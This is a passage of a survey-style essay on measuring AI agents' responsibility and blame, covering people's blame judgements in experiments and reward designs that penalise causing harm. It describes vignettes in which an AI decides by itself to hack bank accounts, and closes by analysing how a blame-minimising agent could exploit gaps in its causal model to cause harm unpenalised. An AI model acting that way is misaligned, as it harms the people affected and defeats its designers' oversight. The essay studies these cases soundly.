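FeAR does not count harm that restricts nobody. A robot that breaks a plate, or drives through a puddle and soaks a passer-by, may leave everyone's safe moves unchanged. A more serious gap arises because FeAR scores every reference move 0. Suppose a car's reference move is to keep its speed, and it does so when a child runs out in front of it. The car scores 0 even if it had time to brake. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, a paper on responsibility in temporal logic, separates active responsibility, for making something happen, from passive responsibility, for letting it happen. FeAR can capture passive responsibility only if the reference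 move is to intervene (here, to brake).

The measure covers a single short period. An agent that now makes its reference move scores 0 for the present moment, even if a minute earlier it restricted what someone else could do. The 2025 version has the same limitation.

An agent's FeAR score doesn't depend on its knowledge or intentions either. A robot that stops because its battery has died gets the same score as one that stops in the same place to make a pedestrian late. Beckers explains in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that moral responsibility is usually thought to require both that an agent caused the outcome and that it was in some way aware of the possible moral consequences. FeAR addresses only the first condition.

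George and colleagues accept this and propose using the measure to search large collections of traffic data for encounters with high scores, which people could then examine for knowledge, motive and legal fault. That seems a sensible use of high scores, but a score of 0 should not clear anyone, because the driver who had time to brake for the child would also score 0.

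## How people assign cause and blame to AI systems

Conduct is socially acceptable only if people accept it, so a designer needs to know how people assign responsibility and whether the formulas match their judgments. For example, few bystanders would accept a responsibility score of 0 for the driver who had time to brake for the child.

Psychologists also distinguish between cause, responsibility and blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that an excuse can reduce blame while responsibility remains.

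### A bank hacked on request

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. Each participant read one story about a user and a widely used AI system. The story ends with the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the hack, how much it was to blame, and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the hack would have been without each party's contribution.

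In the first experiment, with 50 people, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI higher than Brown for causality (80.4 versus 42.2, effect size 0.78), blame (78.4 versus 45.0, effect size 0.66) and foreseeability (67.9 versus 38.1, effect size 0.69). By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Participants also thought the hack would have been less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Brown (38.3), with an effect size of 0.60. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

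The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. (The paper reports 159 recruits, but group sizes that add up to 162.)

| What the AI decided | Causality: Brown | Causality: AI | Effect size | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, Brown ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | 0.52 | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 0.69 | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
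| The goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 | 0.58 | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

Foreseeability followed the same pattern. The last two rows do not differ significantly, which is surprising because in the last version Brown only tells the AI that he wants money for a political campaign and requests nothing. People still gave him nearly half the maximum blame.

### The same act by a person

The third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. The table compares these ratings with those for the same roles in the second experiment.

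| Role | Causality: human | Causality: AI | Effect size | Blame: human | Blame: AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 | 0.88 | 86.8 | 57.3 | 0.99 |
| Carries out that order | 84.4 | 62.2 | 0.88 | 87.1 | 47.5 | 1.51 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 | 0.77 | 49.7 | 25.9 | 0.73 |
| Chooses to hack and does it | 92.7 | 79.5 | 0.73 | 93.9 | 73.8 | 0.94 |

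The human received higher ratings than the AI in every role. When both parties set out to hack the bank, people judged the human more causal whether he gave the order or carried it out. When only one party chose to hack the bank, people judged that party more causal, whether it was the human or the AI. The gap was widest when the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack the bank. The paper reports an effect size of −0.28 for causality in that version, but its test statistic implies about 1.8.

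Carro and Lagnado conclude that intention outweighs distance from the outcome, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In every version where only one party intended the hack, that party also carried it out, so either intention or closeness to the outcome could explain the ratings. The version in which Brown orders the hack is better evidence, because people rated him 20 points higher than the AI even though he was a step further from the loss. However, his intention, his control over the AI or simply his being human could explain that difference.

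In an earlier study where both parties were human, people generally judged the one who carried out the act to be more of a cause. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that people hold this "implementer" responsible because implementers know what they are trying to do and directly cause the outcome. An AI following orders may not seem free to refuse, which would explain why its closeness to the outcome counted for less.

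### Developers and parts of a system

The fourth experiment, again with 160 people, added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the means, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping.

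| Version | Party | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hack | Brown | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 |
| | AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 |
| | Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| AI chose the means | Brown | 38.1 | 36.4 | 25.1 |
| | AI | 73.3 | 68.5 | 60.5 |
| | Developer | 81.8 | 82.2 | 61.7 |

The developer's causality rating did not differ significantly from Brown's in the first version (effect size 0.27) or from the AI's in the second (0.29). Brown's and the AI's ratings differed much more from each other, with effect sizes of 1.11 and 1.23. In the second version, people blamed the developer more than the AI that did the hacking (0.46).

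Carro and Lagnado also report that when the AI chose the means, adding the developer lowered Brown's causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but left the AI's rating unchanged. However, the story with the developer also left out Brown's political ambitions, which the earlier story had mentioned. This omission may account for much of the fall, since his rating was 42.2 in the first experiment, which also left them out.

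The fifth experiment, with 160 people, split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown ordered the hack, participants gave him a causality score of 88.7, the tool 56.7 and the language model 51.8. The difference between the tool and the language model was not significant. When the AI chose the means, the tool scored 78.4 and the language model 68.7, a significant but fairly small difference (0.34). The difference in blame was similar (0.30). People therefore judged the part nearer the outcome more causal only when the AI had some freedom. Nearness may not explain this difference, because the story described the tool, but not the language model, as acting "autonomously".

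All five experiments used variations on one crime, so the preference for blaming humans may not hold in other situations. Earlier research is mixed. Among the studies that Carro and Lagnado review, one found that people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision on a farm. Another found that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

### Testing the formula in team games

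In a simple causal model of the second experiment, Brown's order and the AI's hacking are both necessary for the loss, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants' estimates of what would have happened without each party were also nearly equal, at 24.0 and 21.8 out of 100, but their ratings of cause and blame differed more between the two.

Chockler and Halpern's measure has done better in team games, where the players' characters and intentions hardly matter. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, asked 40 people to judge players who each had to click on a moving dot a set number of times. Some teams won if any one player succeeded, some won only if everyone did, and others combined these rules. The researchers compared people's ratings of one player's responsibility with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and with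 the player's "criticality", or how much the team needed that player before the game began. A player whose success is essential has full criticality, while players who can stand in for one another share it equally.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 |
| But-for test alone | 0.74 |
| Degree of responsibility alone | 0.77 |
| But-for test and criticality | 0.89 |
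| Degree of responsibility and criticality | 0.90 |

The degree of responsibility performed only slightly better than the but-for test, because the two made very similar predictions for these games. It does better when a player's success or failure would not have changed the result. In one set of games with equal criticality, the average rating was 82 or 90 when the player was already decisive, 58 when one other result would have had to change to make the player decisive, and 48 when two would have had to change. The but-for test assigns no responsibility in the last two cases.

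Adding criticality corrects a more serious error. Suppose all four players fail. If one success would have been enough, any player could have saved the team, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed four successes, three other results would have to change before a player became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/4. Participants instead held a player more responsible when the team had needed everyone to succeed.

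*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) studied how people blame members of a team that wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. If everyone fails, A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if C succeeds, because only D's result has to change before A's matters, and falls to 1/4 if B succeeds, because B's success makes A's unnecessary. People also blamed A more when C succeeded than when B did. A rule that divides blame equally among those who failed cannot explain this difference, since three players failed in both cases. But when all four failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four have a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

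People also consider how badly someone failed. In an earlier game, players estimated the number of triangles in a drawing, and those who made larger errors received more blame even when the size made no difference to the result. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science for AI researchers, favours Chockler and Halpern's measure partly because it predicted ratings in that game better than the alternatives did. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) more cautiously claims a match "at a qualitative level".

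Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) found in *Making a positive difference* that people judge how critical someone is by imagining the successes that person could contribute to, and ignore the possible failures. A penalty for harm would have to account for those failures.

### What an act reveals about the agent

Once people know something about the agent, they judge the agent's character as well as its causal role. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) studied votes in five-member political committees. In the first experiment, 40 people rated how surprising and how important one member's vote was in each of 27 cases.

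The average surprise ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with a model that predicted each vote from the member's party and the other votes, and 0.95 with whether the member had voted with their party. People's ratings of importance depended on more than the degree of responsibility. A member who cast the only vote needed to pass a policy and a member whose policy needed all five votes both have a degree of 1, but people rated the first member's vote 22 points more important.

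Together, the surprise and importance ratings predicted how much responsibility other participants assigned to each member. In cases with a moral element, importance mattered more for judgements of responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgements of wrongdoing. *Lucky or clever?* describes a related model, in which people blame someone for a bad outcome to the extent that the act lowers their expectations of that person.

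If a delivery robot with a perfect record races through a stall, this is more surprising than the same act by a robot known to be reckless, so these models predict more blame for the robot with the perfect record. But Langenhoff and colleagues also describe a theory by the psychologist Mark Alicke, in which people feel a stronger desire to blame someone of dubious character and then exaggerate that person's causal role. That theory predicts more blame for the reckless robot. Both robots would have the same degree of blameworthiness if they had the same information and options.

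Foreseeability and autonomy can move people's blame judgements even further from the formula. When Brown ordered the hack in the fourth experiment, participants rated its likelihood at 58.8 out of 100 without him and 23.8 without the AI. If the hack was certain given what everyone did, and refusing had no downside, those estimates give a degree of blameworthiness of about 0.41 for Brown and 0.76 for the AI. But participants blamed Brown more, rating him 87.5 and the AI 49.2. The formula should use Brown's own beliefs, and he may have thought the hack would never happen without him. That would raise his degree of blameworthiness but not lower the AI's.

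### Whether to correct the formula

Researchers who want formulas to match people's judgements can point out that the formulas were largely built on intuitions. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which two people have the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, although intuition suggests that the one who dumped 900 pounds should bear more. Halpern also co-wrote the voting study, which adds character as a factor in his measure. Carro and Lagnado note that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, so a formula that ignores it may be of little use in court.

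*Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) applies this approach to reinforcement learning. Under a simple counterfactual test, an agent standing still beside a box controls the box's position, because it could have pushed the box. People would not say the agent controls it, since boxes normally stay where they are. The method therefore compares what happened with what normally happens and attributes the difference to the agent. However, it calculates the "normal" outcome as an average over the agent's possible actions, which does not account for social norms. If most available actions broke a plate, breaking it would count as normal.

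The opposing view is that people's judgements are biased and a designer should not copy them. Alicke's theory is one reason to think so. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are also good at imagining causal models that favour their own side in a dispute. But not every asymmetry in blame is a bias. Mandel found that people blamed an innocent person less because a negligent person had also contributed to the harm, but did not blame the negligent person less because of the innocent person's contribution. Many ethicists would consider this asymmetry correct.

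An alternative to fitting ratings is to state in advance what a good measure must do. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) requires, for example, that every group have a strategy that guarantees it bears no responsibility for what happens. This approach still relies partly on intuition, because some of the paper's other requirements are judgments about particular cases. Clark Glymour and colleagues object that philosophers have built their definitions on intuitions about a few small causal structures, and that adding variables produces new counterexamples. Lagnado and colleagues largely accept this criticism. The same objection applies to a formula fitted to ratings of four-player games.

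A mismatch between a formula and people's judgements is good evidence against the formula when people are responding to a relevant fact that it omits. Criticality is one such fact, because players whom the team depends on have more reason to take care. The gap between how people judge humans and AI systems is harder to interpret. It is reasonable if the human could have refused an order and the AI could not, but if both could have refused, it looks like a prejudice about who is in charge. Carro and Lagnado worry that people may overestimate how much control humans have over advanced AI. No participant saw the same act performed by both a human and an AI, so none had the chance to notice that they judged the two differently and to defend or revise that judgement.

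The choice also depends on what the number is for. People blamed the AI about a third less when it was ordered to hack the bank than when it chose to (47 against 74). An investigator dividing blame between an AI and its user might reasonably apply that reduction. A designer who built it into a robot's penalties would teach the robot that harm is less serious when somebody has ordered it.

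## Training agents to avoid being the cause of harm

A measure of blame can change what an agent learns only if it is part of the agent's reward. In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) built an agent whose penalty for a bad outcome depends on how much the agent is to blame.

### A fire that comes anyway

Albert is camping in a dry forest and can light his campfire at a safe spot or an unsafe one. The unsafe spot is easier to reach, so camping there gives a reward of 20, while camping safely gives 10. But an unsafe campfire burns down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. An arsonist will also burn down the forest sooner or later, whatever Albert does. The total return is therefore −90 for camping safely, −80 for camping unsafely and −100 for not camping, so an agent that only maximises its return learns to burn down the forest itself.

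Herlau replaces the fixed penalty for the fire with one that depends on blame. The designer supplies a small causal model with variables for Albert's choice (A is 0 for no camping, 1 for safe camping and 2 for unsafe camping), the arsonist (P is 1 if he starts a fire) and the forest fire, which occurs if A is 2 or P is 1. The designer also specifies how the simulation's states set the model's exogenous variables. Each of these variables starts at 0, takes the first nonzero value that a state gives it, and keeps that value until the episode ends.

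If the forest burns, the program searches for every actual cause of the fire and calculates how far the agent is to blame for each. The penalty is 100 times the highest of these figures. The agent has to learn from experience which variables it can influence. The program starts tracking a possible cause only after that cause has produced a fire, so the agent must burn down the forest at least once during training.

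### Blame as lost time

The agent is to blame for an event to the extent that it made the event happen sooner. If T is the expected number of steps until the event, given what the agent does, and T⁺ is the longest delay it could have achieved, its blame is

1 − T/T⁺.

If Albert could have delayed an event for 50 steps but his action makes it happen after 5, his blame is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. The program learns these times much as Q-learning learns returns, by updating each estimate from the estimate at the next step.

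Herlau uses time because probabilities are misleading here. An unsafe campfire burns the forest and ends the episode before the arsonist has acted, so judging by probabilities, Albert seems able to prevent the arson by burning the forest first. To avoid this, the program treats an event that has not happened by the end of an episode as if it would have happened some steps later. The delay is ten steps on average, though Herlau reports that other figures also worked.

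The program stores T⁺ and reduces it by one at each step, so faultless conduct after a catastrophic act does not erase the blame. The blame lapses if the agent returns to a state where the event is again far off. A habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day when he is driving carefully therefore incurs no blame. Unlike the degree of blameworthiness, this measure ignores what the agent would have had to give up to act better. The agent considers that sacrifice only when it weighs the penalty against its other rewards.

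With Herlau's estimates of blame, the three choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Reward for camping | Return if the fire costs 100 | Blame | Return if the fire costs 100 × blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camping | 0 | −100 | 0.002 | −0.2 |
| Safe | 10 | −90 | 0.002 | 9.8 |
| Unsafe | 20 | −80 | 0.989 | −78.9 |

The 0.002 is Albert's blame for the arsonist's fire, which he can do almost nothing to delay. In the last column, safe camping is clearly best.

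Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind and tested each for 100 episodes, with a 10% chance at every step that the arsonist would strike. The returns below include the full penalty for the fire, whoever caused it.

| p_A | Return, Q-learning | Return, blame-aware agent | Blame for the unsafe campfire | Blame for the arsonist's fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80.000 | −90.008 | 0.989 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | −82.286 | −90.640 | 0.741 | 0.016 |

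The blame-aware agent camped safely, even though this gave the lower return. The text describes p_A as the chance that an action has no effect, but the results make sense only if it is the chance that an action takes effect. Under the text's description, no action would have any effect when p_A is 1, so the agent would never camp and its return would be −100.

The fall in blame to 0.741 points to a weakness in the method, which reduces the penalty twice for the same uncertainty. The figure is close to 0.7, the chance that an attempt at unsafe camping succeeds, yet the penalty already applies only when the attempt succeeds. Suppose a delivery robot that drives fast past a table has a one in ten chance of knocking it over, and that the expected time until it knocks the table over is otherwise ten steps. Driving fast lowers the expected time to nine steps, so the blame is 0.1. If the damage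 counts as 100, the robot is penalised 10 one time in ten, or 1 on average, although it does 10 worth of damage on average. A designer can avoid this by having the variable record the decision to drive fast, which the robot fully controls, instead of the knock.

### Whether the definition of cause matters

Herlau uses the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and claims that the practical differences between versions are "minute", but they are not minute if both fires occur. As with the lightning and the match, the 2005 version counts the unsafe campfire by itself as a cause, while the modified version counts only the two fires together as a cause.

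Under the modified version, a program that looked only for single causes would find none and impose no penalty, so Albert would earn 20 by camping unsafely and 10 by camping safely. A program that included joint causes would have to calculate Albert's blame for the pair of events, which is complete only when the arsonist has also acted. Suppose the pair takes 10 steps to complete if Albert camps unsafely, and the program assumes it would otherwise have taken 20. Albert's blame is then 0.5, and the resulting penalty of 50 still deters him. If the program assumes 11 steps, his blame is 0.09, and the penalty of 9 is less than the extra 10 he earns at the unsafe spot. Penalising the agent for any part of a cause would restore the intended result.

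The experiment does not test Herlau's claim, because the episode usually ends before both fires can occur. When the unsafe campfire burns the forest, P is still 0, and even the simple but-for test identifies the campfire as the cause. In a case this small, a designer could get the same behaviour by writing "−100 if the fire started at the campfire". Herlau accepts that a suitable reward could prevent the unwanted behaviour, but argues that a formal definition of cause should determine the change to the reward.

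### Blame as a separate objective

Herlau adds the penalty to the task reward, but a designer could keep the two as separate components of a vector. Safe camping would then return (10, −0.002) and unsafe camping (20, −0.989). If blame has a weight of w, unsafe camping scores higher only when 20 − 0.989w exceeds 10 − 0.002w, or when w is below about 10.1. In the noisier condition the threshold is 10/0.741, or about 13.5. Herlau's penalty of 100 is equivalent to a weight of 100, far more than is needed to make safe camping score higher.

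This is the same calculation as for a sufficient ethical weight, but blame is harder to use than the ethical rewards described earlier. Its value depends on the agent's past actions, so the agent's state must include the longest delay and the current values of the causal variables. The expected times also depend on the agent's policy, so the blame for an action changes as the agent learns, but an algorithm that computes a convex coverage set needs fixed rewards.

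Ranking blame above the task would require some tolerance for error. If the estimated blame were 0.002 for camping safely and 0.001 for staying at home, a strict lexicographic ordering would keep Albert at home.

A brief search found no study that trains an agent with causal blame as one objective in a reward vector. Mu and Najib subtract a multiple of responsibility from each agent's payoff, but they compute equilibria and do not train agents. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) comes closest, but it uses responsibility to constrain learning instead of adding it to the reward. In the simulation, automated cars join a motorway among simulated human drivers. Each car has a task reward and a separate safety cost with a set limit.

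To assess an action, a learned model generates eight possible futures, each five steps long, for the car and the others it influences. The average cost of the worst two is the action's risk. The car's responsibility is how much its actual action raises this risk above the average for a more cautious version of its current policy. Only increases count, so a car cannot offset the danger to one driver by making more room for another, which averaging FeAR scores would allow. When a policy update would break a safety limit, cars with more responsibility must reduce their risk more. If no update can achieve these reductions, the algorithm stops requiring them and keeps only the safety limits.

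Comparing a car with a cautious version of itself assigns less responsibility to cars that routinely take risks. Suppose an action has a risk of 5 and the only alternative has a risk of 1. With Teng and colleagues' settings, a car that normally takes each action half the time has a responsibility of 3.9 for the dangerous one. A car that normally takes the dangerous action 99% of the time has a responsibility of only 1.4 for it, because even its cautious version takes that action more than half the time.

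The table compares the full method with a version that assigns the same responsibility to every car.

| Traffic | Responsibility | Successful merges | Episodes with a crash | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | By cause | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 |
| Light | Equal | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 |
| Medium | By cause | 50.7% | 2.7% | 22.8 |
| Medium | Equal | 49.7% | 5.3% | 16.7 |
| Heavy | By cause | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 |
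| Heavy | Equal | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 |

The clearest benefit is faster driving, presumably because equal requirements slow down cars that pose little danger. Crashes were also less common with causal responsibility, but in heavy traffic the difference was within the variation between runs.

### Learning which effects the agent controls

Herlau's agent learns its influence over variables chosen by a designer. Corcoll and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn from images which changes the agent controls. One branch of the network receives the current image and the agent's action, while the other receives only the image. The second branch is trained to predict as much of the next change as possible, leaving the first to predict the part that depends on the action.

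In one of the paper's examples, a bomb is about to explode beside the agent, which loses health unless it moves right. The method should attribute the lost health to the agent, but not the explosion, which happens whatever the agent does. But if moving left, moving right and staying still were the only actions and the damage were 1 point, the average loss would be 0.67. The method treats the average as normal, so it would attribute only 0.33 points of the damage to an agent that stayed still.

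In tests, the network separated the agent's movements from those of a randomly moving spider, and correctly linked a distant light turning on to the agent pressing a button. Corcoll and colleagues use these predictions to encourage exploration by rewarding the agent for finding new ways to affect its surroundings. They could also help a designer decide which harms to count against an agent, but they do not distinguish harm from other effects.

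### Harm compared with a default

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) ask how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. Suppose half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so a reward for survival does not favour either.

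| | Survival | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures 60%, no effect on 40% | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Cures 80%, kills 20% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last column shows the expected harm. It is 10% for the second treatment because half of the 20% of patients it kills would have survived without treatment. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the patient's utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With any positive λ, the agent prefers the first treatment.

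They prove that no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can avoid harm reliably. If outcomes matter to the user and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, some change in how outcomes arise will make a needlessly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains. A weighted sum of several outcome rewards is also an objective of this kind, so the theorem still applies when the rewards are separated. To avoid harm reliably, at least one reward would have to depend on what would have happened otherwise.

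As an illustration, they calculated doses of the drug aripiprazole from a statistical model fitted to clinical trial data. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day, and the best dose with λ at 100 was 17.3 mg. Under the model, a lower dose could cut harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

The simple version of this measure fails in the camping case. If the default is not to camp, the forest burns anyway, so Albert's unsafe campfire does no counterfactual harm and he would still light it. Richens and colleagues provide a more complex measure, which accounts for the path from action to outcome, for situations the simple one does not handle.

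Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related penalty to decisions made over time. They estimate the chance that a patient will do worse under the chosen treatment than under a reference treatment, multiply it by a weight β, and subtract the product from the outcome. Their analysis treats expected outcome and expected harm separately, but the agent learns from the combined figure.

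They tested the method on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. In one set of results, a penalty with β = 3 lowered the average outcome to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12%, while β = 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%.

The harm rate depends on ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. ρ cannot be estimated from data, because no patient receives both treatments at the same time. Suppose the chosen treatment is better by 1 on average and outcomes under each treatment have a standard deviation of 1. By Li and colleagues' formula, the harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and about 1% if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values, but they report a harm rate of 27% for the unpenalised policy at every value of ρ. By their formula, that rate should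 change with ρ, so their results do not show how uncertain it is.

### Clean hands

An agent that avoids causing harm might stand by while something worse happens. Herlau's stated principle, that one is not to blame for events one did not cause, seems to allow this. His formula is stricter, because it measures blame against the longest delay the agent could have achieved. If Albert could delay the arsonist from 10 steps to 100 by calling a ranger, failing to call would give him a blame of 0.9 and a penalty of 90. The simulation did not test this, because it gave Albert no way to delay the arsonist. The formula also leaves out what Albert would have to give up to cause a delay, so a large penalty could lead him to spend all his time guarding the forest.

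A penalty for counterfactual harm is more open to the objection if the default is to do nothing. Suppose a robot can stop a runaway cart from breaking ten stallholders' plates, one each, by breaking someone else's plate. Breaking the plate improves the total by 9 and does 1 unit of harm, so the robot acts only if λ is below 9. With λ at 100, as in the dosing example, it would let a hundred plates break rather than break one itself. A designer who gave damage and blame separate weights would face the same choice. Some people would accept a high λ because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it, but the designer should choose the trade-off deliberately.

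In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) show how a small change in the reward determines whether an agent helps others. Their agent finishes its task before the others begin theirs, and its reward includes the returns the others can then expect. If they could expect returns of 10 before the agent acted and 14 afterwards, its reward includes 14, before weighting. A more limited version caps this amount at the starting value of 10, so the agent loses reward by leaving others worse off but gains none by leaving them better off. The researchers point out that even this agent might do some damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

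Rewarding agents for overall welfare gives them a reason to prevent harm they did not cause, but it ignores which agent caused the harm. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) trains simulated berry pickers by comparing everyone's welfare before and after each action, under three ethical principles. An agent can therefore be penalised when another agent's action lowers welfare.

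*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) defines responsibility in a way that does not excuse inaction. An agent anticipates responsibility if a value is violated and it could have done more to secure that value. To minimise this responsibility, the agent must therefore do as much as possible for the value, even when it cannot guarantee success. The paper extends the idea to several values and includes a version that allows for excuses, which an agent needs when it cannot do as much as possible for every value at once.

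### Exploiting errors in the causal model

An agent trained to minimise blame will take advantage of any harm that the causal model fails to attribute to it. In Herlau's method, each exogenous variable keeps the first new value it receives. If Albert could light a safe campfire and later move it to the unsafe spot, the model would still record safe camping, and he could burn down the forest without blame. He could also leave embers that flare up after the episode ends. A designer could correct both faults, but a learning agent may find them before the designer does.

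Data may not show which causal model is correct. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a paper on assigning responsibility to language-model agents that use tools, gives the example of a failed run with two errors. Either error alone might have been enough to cause the failure, or both might have been necessary. Correcting one error would prevent the failure only if both were necessary, but the record of the run is the same in either case. If a designer wrongly assumed that either error was enough and used a but-for test, an agent would escape blame whenever another agent also made a mistake.

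Learning the causal links from data introduces other errors. Teng and colleagues tested their method on three simulated vehicles, A, B and C, that shared a hidden preference for certain manoeuvres. A influenced B and B influenced C, but A did not directly influence C. A version of the method that did not account for the hidden preference often inferred all four possible false links. The full method did much better when the real influences were strong, but when they were weakest it still inferred a direct link from A to C 68% of the time. An agent trained using a causal model with such false links could be penalised for risks it did not create.

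One precaution is to calculate blame under several plausible models and penalise the agent for the highest result. This would make it harder for the agent to exploit an error in any one model, though an error common to all of them would remain. It would also make the agent more cautious, because it would be penalised for some harms it had not caused.
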